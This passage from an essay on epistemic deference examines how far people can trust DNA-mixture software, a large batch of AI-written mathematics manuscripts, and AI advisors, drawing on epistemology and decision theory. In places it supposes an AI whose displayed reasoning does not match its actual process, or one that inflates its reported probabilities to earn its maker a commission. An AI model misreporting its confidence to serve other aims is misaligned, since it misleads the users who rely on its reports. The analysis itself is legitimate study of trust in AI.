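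The contributor tests exposed a more serious failure. STRmix gave two true contributors a ratio of 0, which implies certainty that they had not contributed. Nearly every locus favoured inclusion, but in each case one locus had a ratio of 0, which made the whole product 0. When Riman and colleagues ran the program for longer, both ratios rose above 10^19. The mistake came from incomplete sampling, and the diagnostic checks that analysts should run in real cases might well have caught it. Still, neither ratio came close to satisfying the bound.

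The two programs separated contributors from non-contributors about equally well, with no statistically significant difference in AUC. Some of their individual ratios were almost identical, but others differed by a factor of more than a million. Among contributors to two-person mixtures, about 10% of the ratios differed by a factor of at least 1,000, and the differences were larger for non-contributors. The AUCs can be similar despite these differences because AUC measures only ranking. Squaring every ratio, for example, would turn 1,000 into a million and leave the AUC unchanged. Good discrimination is therefore a reason to trust a program's ranking of people, but not the size of its ratios.

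Other comparisons also found broad agreement with large exceptions. In *A comparison of likelihood ratios obtained from EuroForMix and STRmix™* (2021), which used 129 known mixtures, 84% of the two programs' ratios for contributors without rare alleles were within a factor of 100 of each other. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026), a review, describes the programs as agreeing closely, with ratios for mixtures generally within a factor of 10. That description is too reassuring for a court, whose case may be one of the exceptions.

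*A tale of two PG systems* (Greenspoon, Schiermeier-Wood and Jenkins, 2024, *Journal of Forensic Sciences*) is the comparison of TrueAllele and STRmix closest to the federal case. The study used 48 mock casework samples, which gave 152 pairs of ratios. The programs placed about 91% of the pairs in the same category (supportive, non-supportive or inconclusive). In 12 of the 14 pairs that differed, one result was inconclusive. In the other two, one program's result was supportive and the other's was non-supportive.

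The programs agreed less about people who contributed very little DNA. For these contributors, one program's ratios explained about 68% of the variation in the other's, down from over 88%. When Greenspoon and colleagues reran 7 of the 14 mixtures through STRmix with a threshold of 10 rfu, STRmix's ratios for these contributors moved closer to TrueAllele's, much as in the vendor's experiment.

The 91% figure does not measure accuracy, since programs can agree and both be wrong. It also reveals little about the size of the ratios. Depending on where a laboratory drew the line for "inconclusive", ratios of 1/24 and 1/1,200,000 could both count as non-supportive, and the federal case would then be recorded as an agreement.

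### From known mixtures to casework

A good record on known mixtures carries over to a real case only if the mixtures were similar in the respects that affect the result, such as the number of contributors, how many alleles they share, and the amount, condition and proportions of their DNA. Butler and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply an overall statement about reliability to a specific case. They recommend judging each case by tests on samples of similar complexity, but report that the public data are not detailed enough for outsiders to do this. Proficiency tests for analysts have mostly used samples from one person or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA.

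Thompson makes the same demand in *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (Thompson, 2023), citing a US presidential science council's advice that judges should ask whether published tests cover the kind of sample before them. The council also rejected a claim it attributed to Perlin, that his method could not possibly implicate the wrong person. Perlin denies having said this, but the STRmix developer John Buckleton, who was at the meeting, remembers him saying it.

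A test can closely match a case and still leave out a source of error. Riman and colleagues told both programs the true number of contributors, but *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence* (2025) notes that in casework this number is always unknown and the expert has to estimate it. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the programs also tend to assume that contributors are unrelated. Simulations in *Decreased accuracy of forensic DNA mixture analysis* (2024) found lower accuracy for groups with less genetic diversity. Some faults are easier to find by reading the code. Outside audits of the Forensic Statistical Tool, developed by New York City's DNA laboratory and no longer in use, found problems that could affect individual cases.

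Butler and colleagues set out to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is. After public comments on their 2021 draft, they concluded that they could not do so for the ratios, largely because there is no true ratio to compare them with. But laboratories can test the bound without knowing any true ratio, so that reason is not decisive. The shortage of similar samples is a bigger obstacle. The largest validation study described in *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* covered 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories. Sorting them evenly by three numbers of contributors, four amounts of DNA, four mixing proportions and two levels of degradation would leave about 29 mixtures in each of the 96 groups.

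That is too few to test a very large ratio, but a modest one can be tested. To support STRmix's figure in the federal case, a laboratory would need about 71 independent tests on contributors to similar mixtures, none of whom received a ratio of 1/24 or less. This would give the court a reason to accept an exclusion of at least that strength, though it would not show that 24 is the true value. TrueAllele's larger figure would still depend on its model being right about faint peaks, because no laboratory could prepare the millions of similar mixtures needed to test it.

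## Deferring to an AI as an authority: the unchecked proof

A juror has to trust someone else's likelihood ratio because she cannot calculate it herself. Readers of mathematics often have to trust a proof in the same way, even though anyone with enough training can in principle check it. On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model, which the company had not released to the public. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles.

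About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that some results without a Lean proof may be flawed.

Suppose an engineer with a mathematics degree cannot follow the proof in one of the unchecked manuscripts but wants to know whether the theorem is true. For a reliabilist, whether she is justified in believing it depends on how often the model's proofs are right, even if she doesn't know that rate. In *Evidentialism* (1985), Richard Feldman and Earl Conee defended the rival view that justification depends on the believer's evidence.

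Under evidentialism, the engineer is not justified in believing the theorem if she has no reason to think the model is reliable, even if it is right 99% of the time. A belief can also be justified under evidentialism and turn out to be false. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after it published them, but a reader who had good evidence for one of those three on 6 October was justified in believing it until she heard about the withdrawal.

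### What has happened to the manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer hypotheses among the changes. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits experts.

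The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three out of 722) doesn't measure the error rate, because it includes only mistakes that somebody had found and could not repair, and few people had had time to look. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and told *New Scientist* that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one was formally verified.

There is more reason to trust the results that come with Lean proofs. When Lean accepts a proof, a small program has checked that every step follows from the ones before. Anyone can run the check again, so a reader need not trust the model or the company. She still has to trust that the formal statement means the same as the English one. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 within the natural numbers gives 0, so a careless translation of a theorem can be much easier to prove than the theorem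 itself. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals.

A different kind of mismatch had already appeared in the same model's best-known result, its September solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. If he is right, the Lean check gives readers good reason to believe the theorem, but no reason to accept the argument in the paper.

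The certificates also lower what a reader should expect of the manuscripts without them. Suppose that 90% of all the main results are correct, including the whole of the certified 42%. The errors then all lie in the other 58%, where the share of correct results is

(0.90 − 0.42) / 0.58 = 83%

If 80% of all the results are correct, the figure for the weaker group is 66%. The engineer's theorem belongs to this group, so she would be too confident if she relied on the figure for the whole release.

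### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

In *Experts* (2001), Goldman asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe when she cannot assess what they say. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (meta-experts), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The engineer has only one "expert" and has to decide whether to believe it at all, but she can look for the same evidence.

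**Arguments.** Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from a debate she does not fully understand, for instance by noticing that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. A novice reading a manuscript has no such exchange to observe. The mathematician who wrote Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, whereas Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Neither the writing nor the citations determine whether a proof is valid, so the engineer learns very little from either.

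She may still be impressed by what looks like careful reasoning. Many products show users some form of a model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it generates before its final answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this text makes a system seem like the kind of thing that thinks, and so like something a person could defer to. People actually defer when they also believe that the system is better than they are. The argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but the paper cites a medical study in which an AI system's explanation contradicted known facts and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

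A valid proof establishes its theorem however the model found it, and a specialist can check it without knowing anything about the model. So for mathematics, Lack and colleagues go too far in wanting to discourage asking models to give users reasons. They object partly because the displayed reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. That warning does apply to the engineer, who can see only that the manuscript has the form of a proof. It also applies to the summaries of the model's attempts that OpenAI published for ten of the proofs. The company calls them reasoning traces, a label that Leech and colleagues reject.

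**Agreement.** As with the audit of diagnostic tools, another expert's endorsement of a proof is evidence that the proof is valid only if she would be less likely to endorse an invalid one. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no evidence. Most of the praise for the manuscripts is also about the release as a whole. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the release began a new era, but the engineer cannot tell from this whether he has read her proof.

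The engineer could ask another AI system. The *Information Age* writer asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence against that result, since GPT-5.6 Sol may be no better than the engineer at judging such a proof. Its approval would also have been weak evidence for the result, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

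**Meta-experts.** OpenAI consulted the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence about how to publish the results. The group did not endorse the results and called their release the start of a process, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* quotes an earlier remark by Timothy Gowers, a professor at the Collège de France and Cambridge, that AI systems had risen within the year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher. Gowers was praising AI in general, and top researchers also publish mistakes.

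Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. His assessment gives the engineer reason to think the theorem is more likely true than not, but less reason to think the proof in front of her is valid, since a proof that needs fixing is not yet valid.

Even a formal appraisal can leave the importance of a result unsettled. In late October, OpenAI announced a separate result about Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe particles, and withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. After the committee released the material in November, a critic complained in a hostile blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, that the committee's assessments mainly covered whether the Lean code matched the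 claims made in words. That check matters, as the Navier–Stokes case showed, but it does not establish how important the result is, which was much of what the critic disputed.

**Interests.** OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, so it had a reason to make its model look good. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had also accused it of using their ideas in the Navier–Stokes solution, which OpenAI denies. But experts were certain to examine the most famous claims, and the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day. The engineer therefore has more reason to doubt how OpenAI chose and described its results than to suspect it of knowingly publishing wrong proofs. OpenAI's interests have almost no bearing on a proof that Lean has checked.

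**Track record.** A novice can often check an expert's record even when she cannot follow the expert's reasoning. Goldman's example is an astronomer who predicts an eclipse, which anyone can later see for themselves. OpenAI's record in mathematics is mixed but improving:

| Date | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős | OpenAI staff withdrew the claim, because GPT-5 had found existing solutions |
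| February 2026 | Attempts at all ten problems in the First Proof challenge | At least five likely correct, and one that OpenAI had been confident about judged wrong |
| August 2026 | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | Published with Lean proofs |
| September 2026 | A case of the Navier–Stokes problem | Published with a Lean proof that differs from the written one |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the second from Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, and the third from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which the company takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness. GPT-5 predates the system that produced the manuscripts, and the February model may too. The first row is better evidence of how carefully OpenAI's staff checked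 their announcements than of what the current model can do.

The Lean proofs in the October release exclude any proof that failed to pass, much as a bail court's records leave out the defendants it detained. So although they look like a better record because they come from the same model and batch, the engineer can't use them alone to estimate how reliable the unchecked proofs are. The engineer would also need to know how often an attempt to formalise one of the unchecked proofs had exposed an error.

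She would also need to know about the problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000. Suppose it truly solved 298 of them, and produced a faulty proof that nobody caught for 2% of the other 3,702. Then about 74 of the 372 results OpenAI published, or one in five, would be faulty. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems the model could not solve, which would help outsiders estimate how many of the published results might be faulty.

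### Whether an AI can be an authority

Some philosophers would say that the engineer should stop assessing the evidence for each theorem once she has established that the model is much better at mathematics than she is. The model would then be an authority for her, as a doctor is for a patient. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) calls an AI system that plays this role an "artificial epistemic authority". Lange starts from Christoph Jäger's definition, on which an authority is in a substantially better position on some subject than the person consulting it and is able and willing to help that person reach the truth, and the person correctly believes this. Lange thinks some AI systems may qualify, provided that authority depends on position and reliability and does not require beliefs.

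Andrea Ferrario and two colleagues reject this in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. They hold that a person who has properly integrated an AI system into her own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and an authority. On their view, the engineer has no obligation to defer to the model alone.

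This fits how mathematicians have received the manuscripts, since many want a person to understand a proof before the community accepts it. But the engineer only wants to know whether the theorem is true, and a source can be good evidence for that without understanding anything. People were right to believe the entries in a table of logarithms, for example, even though the table had no understanding. The argument is stronger when the user needs something that depends on understanding, such as an explanation of why the theorem holds or a judgement about where else the method would work.

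Nick Bostrom takes the opposite position about more capable systems. His principle of epistemic deference, from *Superintelligence* (2014), holds that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so we should defer to it whenever feasible (summarized in the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*). He uses the principle to argue that people should leave much of the work of choosing an AI's goals to the AI, instead of trying to get every detail right beforehand.

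The principle applies to the system's beliefs, but users see only its outputs, which could differ from its beliefs if the system had a reason to mislead them. The principle also assumes that users know they are dealing with a superintelligence. The engineer has to infer this from the same five kinds of evidence, and the record so far supports a much weaker conclusion than general superiority.

### Replacing one's own reasons

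Even if the model is an authority, people still have to decide what to do with their own reasons for believing or doubting a claim. This matters little for the engineer, who has almost no reasons of her own about the theorem. It matters more for a specialist who has worked on a conjecture for years, believes it is false, and then learns that the model has produced a purported proof of it.

Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons for acting instead of being added to them. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea, called preemption, from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On this view, if the specialist recognises the model as an authority on the conjecture, she should accept its conclusion and give her own reasons no weight.

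The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Suppose the specialist and the model disagree about 100 conjectures, and the model is right about 80 of them. If she always adopts its answer, she will be right 80 times. Now suppose she follows it on 75 but keeps her own view on the 25 where she feels most strongly. If the strength of her feelings is unrelated to who is right, she can expect to be right on 60 of the 75 and 5 of the 25, or 65 in total. Giving her own reasons some weight makes her less accurate than the model.

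The result depends on that assumption about her feelings. If she is right on 15 of the 25, the model is right on the other 10 and on 70 of the remaining 75. If she keeps her own view on those 25 and defers on the rest, she gets 70 + 15 = 85 right, compared with 80 if she always defers. The argument therefore supports preemption only for someone who cannot tell when the authority is likely to be wrong.

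The argument can be made more precise with credences. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, penalises a credence of x by (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. If the probability of the claim is p, given everything the specialist knows, including the model's answer, then her expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her expected penalty is smallest when her credence in the conjecture, x, equals the probability that it is true, p. Suppose her credence is 20%, the model's is 80%, and the model's figure is the best guide to the truth, so p = 80%. Her expected penalty is 0.52 if she keeps her own credence, 0.25 if she splits the difference at 50%, and 0.16 if she adopts the model's.

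In practice she will not be certain that the model deserves this much deference. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that it does, and would otherwise keep her own 20%, her credence should be

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

Complete deference on the conjecture is therefore right only if she is certain of the model's authority, or if her doubts about it would not change the answer. Complete deference also demands more than total trust. Totally trusting the model on a question means preferring to use its credences instead of one's own for every decision about that question.

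### Weighing the AI's answer with everything else

Jennifer Lackey and others defend the total evidence view, on which an authority's opinion is one piece of evidence, possibly a very strong one, to be weighed with the rest. Lackey objects that preemption leaves people no way to reject an authority that says something outrageous. If a model with an excellent record produced the claim that there are only finitely many prime numbers, the specialist would know from Euclid's proof that the claim was wrong, but under preemption it seems she should give that proof no weight.

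Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann (2018) defend a version of preemption that is meant to avoid this. They compare learning an authority's judgement to learning that one's own way of assessing a question is less reliable than an available alternative. This is a reason to stop relying on one's own assessment of the question, but it leaves reasons for doubting the authority unaffected. The specialist could therefore treat the claim about primes as a sign that the model has malfunctioned. The reply is reasonable, although she recognises the malfunction only by using her own knowledge of primes. It works best when the model's answer is absurd, and gives less guidance when the answer merely seems unlikely.

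Lange argues that the objections to preemption are more serious for AI than for human authorities. Users who know that a system performs very well may wrongly assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. A system can also shape what its users read and believe, which makes it harder for them to discover that it is misleading them. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons for her conclusion.

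He adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user. That is no longer quite right, because the reasoning they display often contains phrases that suggest reconsideration. Lack and colleagues would answer that such phrases may not reflect what the model is doing. A preemptionist could reply that the doctor can keep thinking about the case, and keep her skills, while letting the system's answer settle what she believes.

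Lange proposes that a user should withhold or revisit deference in four situations, and defer in all others. Applied to the manuscripts, they are:

| When to withhold or revisit deference | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated | The model has shown that it can prove theorems in one field, but the manuscript is about another |
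| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | Experts find the same kind of mistake in several independent proofs |
| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A leading specialist reads the proof and rejects it |
| The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The specialist has an unpublished counterexample |

OpenAI's warning about the results without Lean proofs is a better reason for caution than the sign error in October, because the engineer can hardly treat a proof as authoritative when its publisher does not. The sign error affected three manuscripts, but two depended on the third, so it is closer to one mistake than to a recurring pattern.

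Lange presents this as a total evidence view and says it keeps users engaged, so they are less likely to lose their expertise. But when none of the four situations applies, the user should defer under his rule, which is close to what Constantin and Grundmann recommend. The remaining disagreement is largely about the fourth situation. On the total evidence view, a user's own reasons can still count against an authority, depending on whether the authority has already taken them into account.

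### Counting the same reason twice

In an invented example, the specialist is studying a conjecture that every whole number has a certain property. She starts with even odds that it is true. Her computer checks the first billion numbers and finds no exception. This result was certain if the conjecture is true, and she thinks it had a 25% chance of happening if the conjecture is false. It therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the conjecture by 1/0.25 = 4, and her credence rises to 80%.

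She then consults an AI system. It has her search results and has also found that the conjecture resembles several others that failed only for enormous numbers. This resemblance is eight times as probable if the conjecture is false as if it is true, and it is independent of the search results given whether the conjecture is true. The system also starts from even odds, combines both pieces of evidence correctly, and reports a credence of 33%.

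| Evidence counted | Odds that the conjecture is true | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The search | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The search and the resemblance (the AI's answer) | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| The AI's answer and the search again | 2 to 1 | 67% |

If the specialist treats the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence and then weighs it against her search, she ends up at 67%. She now thinks the conjecture is probably true, although all the evidence that either of them has makes it probably false. Her mistake was to count the search twice. Once she knows the AI's answer, the search should not change her credence any further:

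P(conjecture true | AI's answer and search) = P(conjecture true | AI's answer) = 33%

A preemptionist would say that the AI's answer has replaced the search as her reason. A defender of the total evidence view would say that she should still consider the search, but that it adds no further weight. Both would tell her to be 33% confident in the conjecture.

If the AI had reported 33% without knowing about the search, and its evidence was independent of the search, the right answer would have been 67%. Adopting the AI's figure would have meant ignoring good evidence. If she thinks the AI is equally likely to have taken the search into account or not, and its answer gives her no clue which, her credence should be 50%, halfway between 33% and 67%.

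She may be able to find out by asking the AI for its credence before and after telling it about the search. If it answers 11% and then 33%, it has multiplied its odds by four and counted the search once. If its answer doesn't change, its first answer may already have accounted for the search, or it may have ignored the search. Nobody outside OpenAI could try this with the model behind the manuscripts, because OpenAI had published the proofs without releasing the model.

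## Letting the AI decide: deference as a choice between decision-makers

Many users need a decision more than a credence, and they may have to choose beforehand whether the AI will make it. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) base a theory of deference on this choice. On their account, a person defers to an expert if, for every decision, she would rather use the expert's credences than her own. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney. The expert supplies only the probabilities, and the decisions still serve the person's values.

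### Experts that doubt themselves

The most natural rule for deferring is Reflection, which tells a person to adopt the expert's credences on learning what they are:

P(claim | the expert's credences are C) = C(claim)

If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, someone who follows Reflection becomes 70% confident of rain. The rule fails when the expert might be unsure of its own expertise.

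Suppose a radiologist uses two AI models, A and B. Their maker knows which is more accurate and will pass questions to that model, the expert, without telling her which it is. A assigns a 90% probability to A being the expert, B assigns an 80% probability to B being the expert, and the radiologist thinks the two are equally likely to be. If she supposes that A is the expert, she must be 100% sure of it under that supposition. But Reflection also requires her to adopt A's credences, including its 90% credence that A is the expert, so she cannot satisfy Reflection.

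So Reflection rules out deferring to any expert that might doubt itself. That seems wrong, because whichever model is the expert is closer to the truth about this question than she is, so she would do well to let it decide.

New Reflection avoids the contradiction. It tells her to adopt the credences the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert:

P(claim | the expert's credences are C) = C(claim | the expert's credences are C)

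If A were told that it was the expert, its confidence would also be 100%, so the two requirements now agree. Dorst and colleagues accept New Reflection as necessary for deference but show that it is too weak on its own. Suppose instead that each model gives an 80% probability that the other is more accurate. Telling either model that it was the expert would still raise its confidence in the truth to 100%, so the radiologist still satisfies New Reflection. Now suppose she wins $1 for naming the more accurate model and loses $1 for naming the other. If she leaves the choice to the expert, it will pick the wrong model and she will certainly lose $1, whereas she would break even on average by guessing. New Reflection therefore allows her to defer to an expert that she knows will be wrong.

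### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a principle between the two, which they call total trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t

E is the user's expectation, the average of X's possible values weighted by her credences. If X is the number of days a patient will spend in hospital, and the user learns that the expert expects at least five, she must expect at least five herself. A claim can also be treated as a quantity that equals 1 if true and 0 if false, in which case the estimates are credences.

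The principle allows for self-doubt because it sets a minimum instead of requiring an exact match. In the radiologist's first case, learning that the expert is at least 90% confident in A makes her 100% confident in A, which satisfies the principle. In the second, when she learns that the expert is at least 80% confident in A, she can infer that the expert is B. Her own confidence in A then falls to zero, and total trust fails, as it should.

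Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust is equivalent to each of two other conditions. The first is that, whatever the options, the user expects to do at least as well by leaving the choice to the expert as by choosing any option herself. The second is that she expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if everyone who uses it expects their own estimate to score better than any other fixed number. The Brier score is one example.

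*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari, 2023) gives a more direct proof. It scores estimates by the betting mistakes they would lead someone to make, which makes it easier to see why accuracy and good decisions go together. The penalty is the money lost on bad bets accepted plus the money missed on good bets refused, averaged over the bets that might come up.

It is not enough to trust the expert on every yes-or-no claim. Dorst had conjectured in earlier work that a principle about claims would guarantee good decisions, but Husic and Fitelson, two of his co-authors on the 2021 paper, found a counterexample by computer. In medical dress, it concerns a patient with one of three conditions and an AI whose credences depend on which one the patient has:

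| Actual condition | Doctor's credence | AI's credences in conditions 1, 2 and 3 | Benefit of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 45%, 10%, 45% | +29 |
| 2 | 56% | 15%, 70%, 15% | −3 |
| 3 | 27% | 30%, 10%, 60% | −13 |

For any claim about the condition, such as "it is 1" or "it is not 3", if the doctor learns that the AI's credence is above some threshold, her own credence will be above that threshold too. But the AI expects treatment to help in all three rows, by 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, so it will treat the patient whatever the condition. The doctor expects treatment to do slight harm (−0.26), so she would do better to withhold it. Total trust rules this case out because it also covers quantities such as the benefit of treatment.

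These proofs assume a finite number of possibilities. Weatherson's *Deference and Infinite Frames* shows that three recent results about deference hold in finite cases but do not naturally extend to infinite ones. This is a reason for caution about a general theory of deference, but it matters less for a yes-or-no question on which an AI can give only a few different reports.

### An AI with two reports

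In an invented example, a collector buys old letters. Each is worth $100 to her if it is genuine and nothing if it is forged, though she may never find out which. An AI system examines each letter and reports either a 75% or a 100% chance that it is genuine, equally often. She thinks that 70% of letters are genuine after the first report and all of them after the second. Before seeing a report, her credence that a letter is genuine is therefore

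0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 100% = 85%

Reflection fails, because a report of 75% would leave her 70% confident that a letter is genuine. But she still totally trusts the AI on that question. If she learns only that it reported at least 75%, which it always does, she is 85% confident. If she learns that it reported more than 75%, the report must have been 100%, and she is certain.

Suppose she has to choose, before seeing the report, whether to let the AI decide on a purchase. At a given price, the AI buys the letters whose reported chance is high enough to justify it. Total trust implies that these letters are, on average, worth at least the price to her. For a single claim, trust also requires that her credence be at most t if the AI's report is at most t. This condition also holds, so the letters the AI declines are, on average, worth no more than the price to her. At any price, she can therefore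 expect to do at least as well with the AI as without it.

Now suppose she thinks that only 95% of letters are genuine after a 100% report, which lowers her overall credence to 82.5%. The table gives her expected profit per letter in both cases:

| Price | Collector decides ("always") | AI decides ("always") | Collector decides (95%) | AI decides (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $72 | $13.00 | $13.00 | $10.50 | $10.50 |
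| $80 | $5.00 | $10.00 | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| $97 | $0 | $1.50 | $0 | −$1.00 |

At $97, buying is worthwhile only if the letter is at least 97% likely to be genuine. The AI buys after every 100% report, and she now expects to lose $2 on each of those letters, or $1 averaged over all letters. Without the AI, she would buy nothing and lose nothing. Total trust now fails, but only for purchases that require more than 95% confidence, so she could still leave cheaper ones to the AI.

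The AI is still more accurate than the collector by the Brier score, with an expected penalty of 0.131 against her 0.144. This is an example of what Dorst and colleagues warn about: doing better on one measure of accuracy, even a good one, does not guarantee better decisions. The collector would score better on a measure that gave enough weight to the difference between 95% and 100%.

The example also shows that users can totally trust an AI that reports 100% only if they are certain that the claim is true whenever it does so. Underconfidence is much less of a problem. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an advisor that gives either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. The user is certain that it will rain if the forecast is 60% and stay dry if it is 40%. The advisor's figures are 40 points away from hers, but she should still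 let it choose any simple bet on rain, since it never does worse than she would without its forecast.

### Trust limited to some questions

The collector trusts the AI about whether letters are genuine, but she may have no reason to trust it about which letters she would enjoy owning. Dorst and colleagues call this local deference. A user has local trust in an expert on a question if total trust holds for every quantity that depends only on the answer to that question.

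For an expert that is certain of its own credences, total trust on every question is the same as Reflection. Local trust can be weaker, as it is in the collector's case. Suppose a dealer sees the AI's reports first and offers the collector only the letters that received 75%, at $72 each. The AI would buy them, because it values each at 75% of $100, or $75. The collector values them at $70 and expects to lose $2 on each. This offer depends on what the AI reported as well as on whether the letter is genuine, so it falls outside the question on which she trusts the AI. She would be unwise to give the AI authority over her dealings with anyone who can see its reports.

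Dorst and colleagues prove that anyone who prefers an expert's decisions on a question must have local trust in the expert on that question. They only conjecture the reverse. They prove the equivalence between trust and expected accuracy separately for each quantity, so that result applies to local trust.

Total trust also compares the AI's credence with the one the collector had before seeing its report, so she may still improve on the report after reading it. At $72, the AI buys every letter and earns her an expected $13. If she could read the reports, she would buy only after a report of 100% and expect $14, because she knows enough about the AI to correct its 75% to 70%. The corrected figure is better than either the AI's report or her own earlier credence. The choice between decision-makers therefore matters most when a user has to hand over decisions without reading each report, perhaps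 because there are too many.

### An advisor with other aims

Dorst and colleagues assume that the expert's decisions serve the user's values. Herrmann and colleagues drop this assumption and ask when a user should leave decisions to an AI whose goals differ from the user's.

A person should almost never be willing to leave every decision to an AI. To be willing, she would need the AI to share any preference between actions that she would have after learning its beliefs and values. The proof of this assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values and that the range of possible actions is wide enough. With so many possible decisions, almost any difference in aims will affect at least one of them.

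A user usually hands over a limited set of decisions. Suppose the collector's AI also values a $5 commission that its maker earns on each purchase. Suppose too that letters with a 100% report are always genuine. The AI will pay up to $5 too much. At $103 it would buy every letter with a 100% report, and she would lose $3 on each. But if no seller asks more than $100, she still does at least as well by leaving purchases to the AI as by deciding without it. At prices from $75 to $80, the commission makes it buy letters with a 75% report, but she would have bought every letter at those prices without its help.

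Different aims can also cancel out an advisor's advantage in knowledge. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she would always open it. Bob learns one of the amounts that is not in the box before he decides. If he shared her aims, his decisions would earn her 2.33 on average. But he is equally likely to value opening the box at 4 more or 3 less than she would. In the first case he always opens it. In the second he opens it only when he knows that it doesn't contain the −5. Letting Bob decide therefore earns Alice 1.92 on average, slightly less than the 2 she would get by deciding herself.

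An AI may also have access to options that the user lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. If the AI's worst option is better for the user than her own best option, she should let it decide, even if it is trying to harm her. But greater reach can also give the AI worse options, such as a trade that would lose far more than she could have lost herself.

The collector can avoid part of the problem by taking only the AI's probabilities and applying her own values to them. She would then never pay $103. But an AI optimizing for the commission could report 100% for doubtful letters, and she would have to allow for this when estimating how often its reports are right.

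Herrmann and colleagues concede that real AI systems, especially neural networks, rarely maximise expected utility according to consistent beliefs. They argue that the results are still a useful benchmark, and that sharing aims with a system can only get harder when its beliefs and objectives are hard to discern. This seems to support the warning against handing over everything. It gives less support to a conclusion in favour of deferring on a particular task, because a system without stable preferences may not make the choices that the calculation predicts.

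### Where the prior comes from

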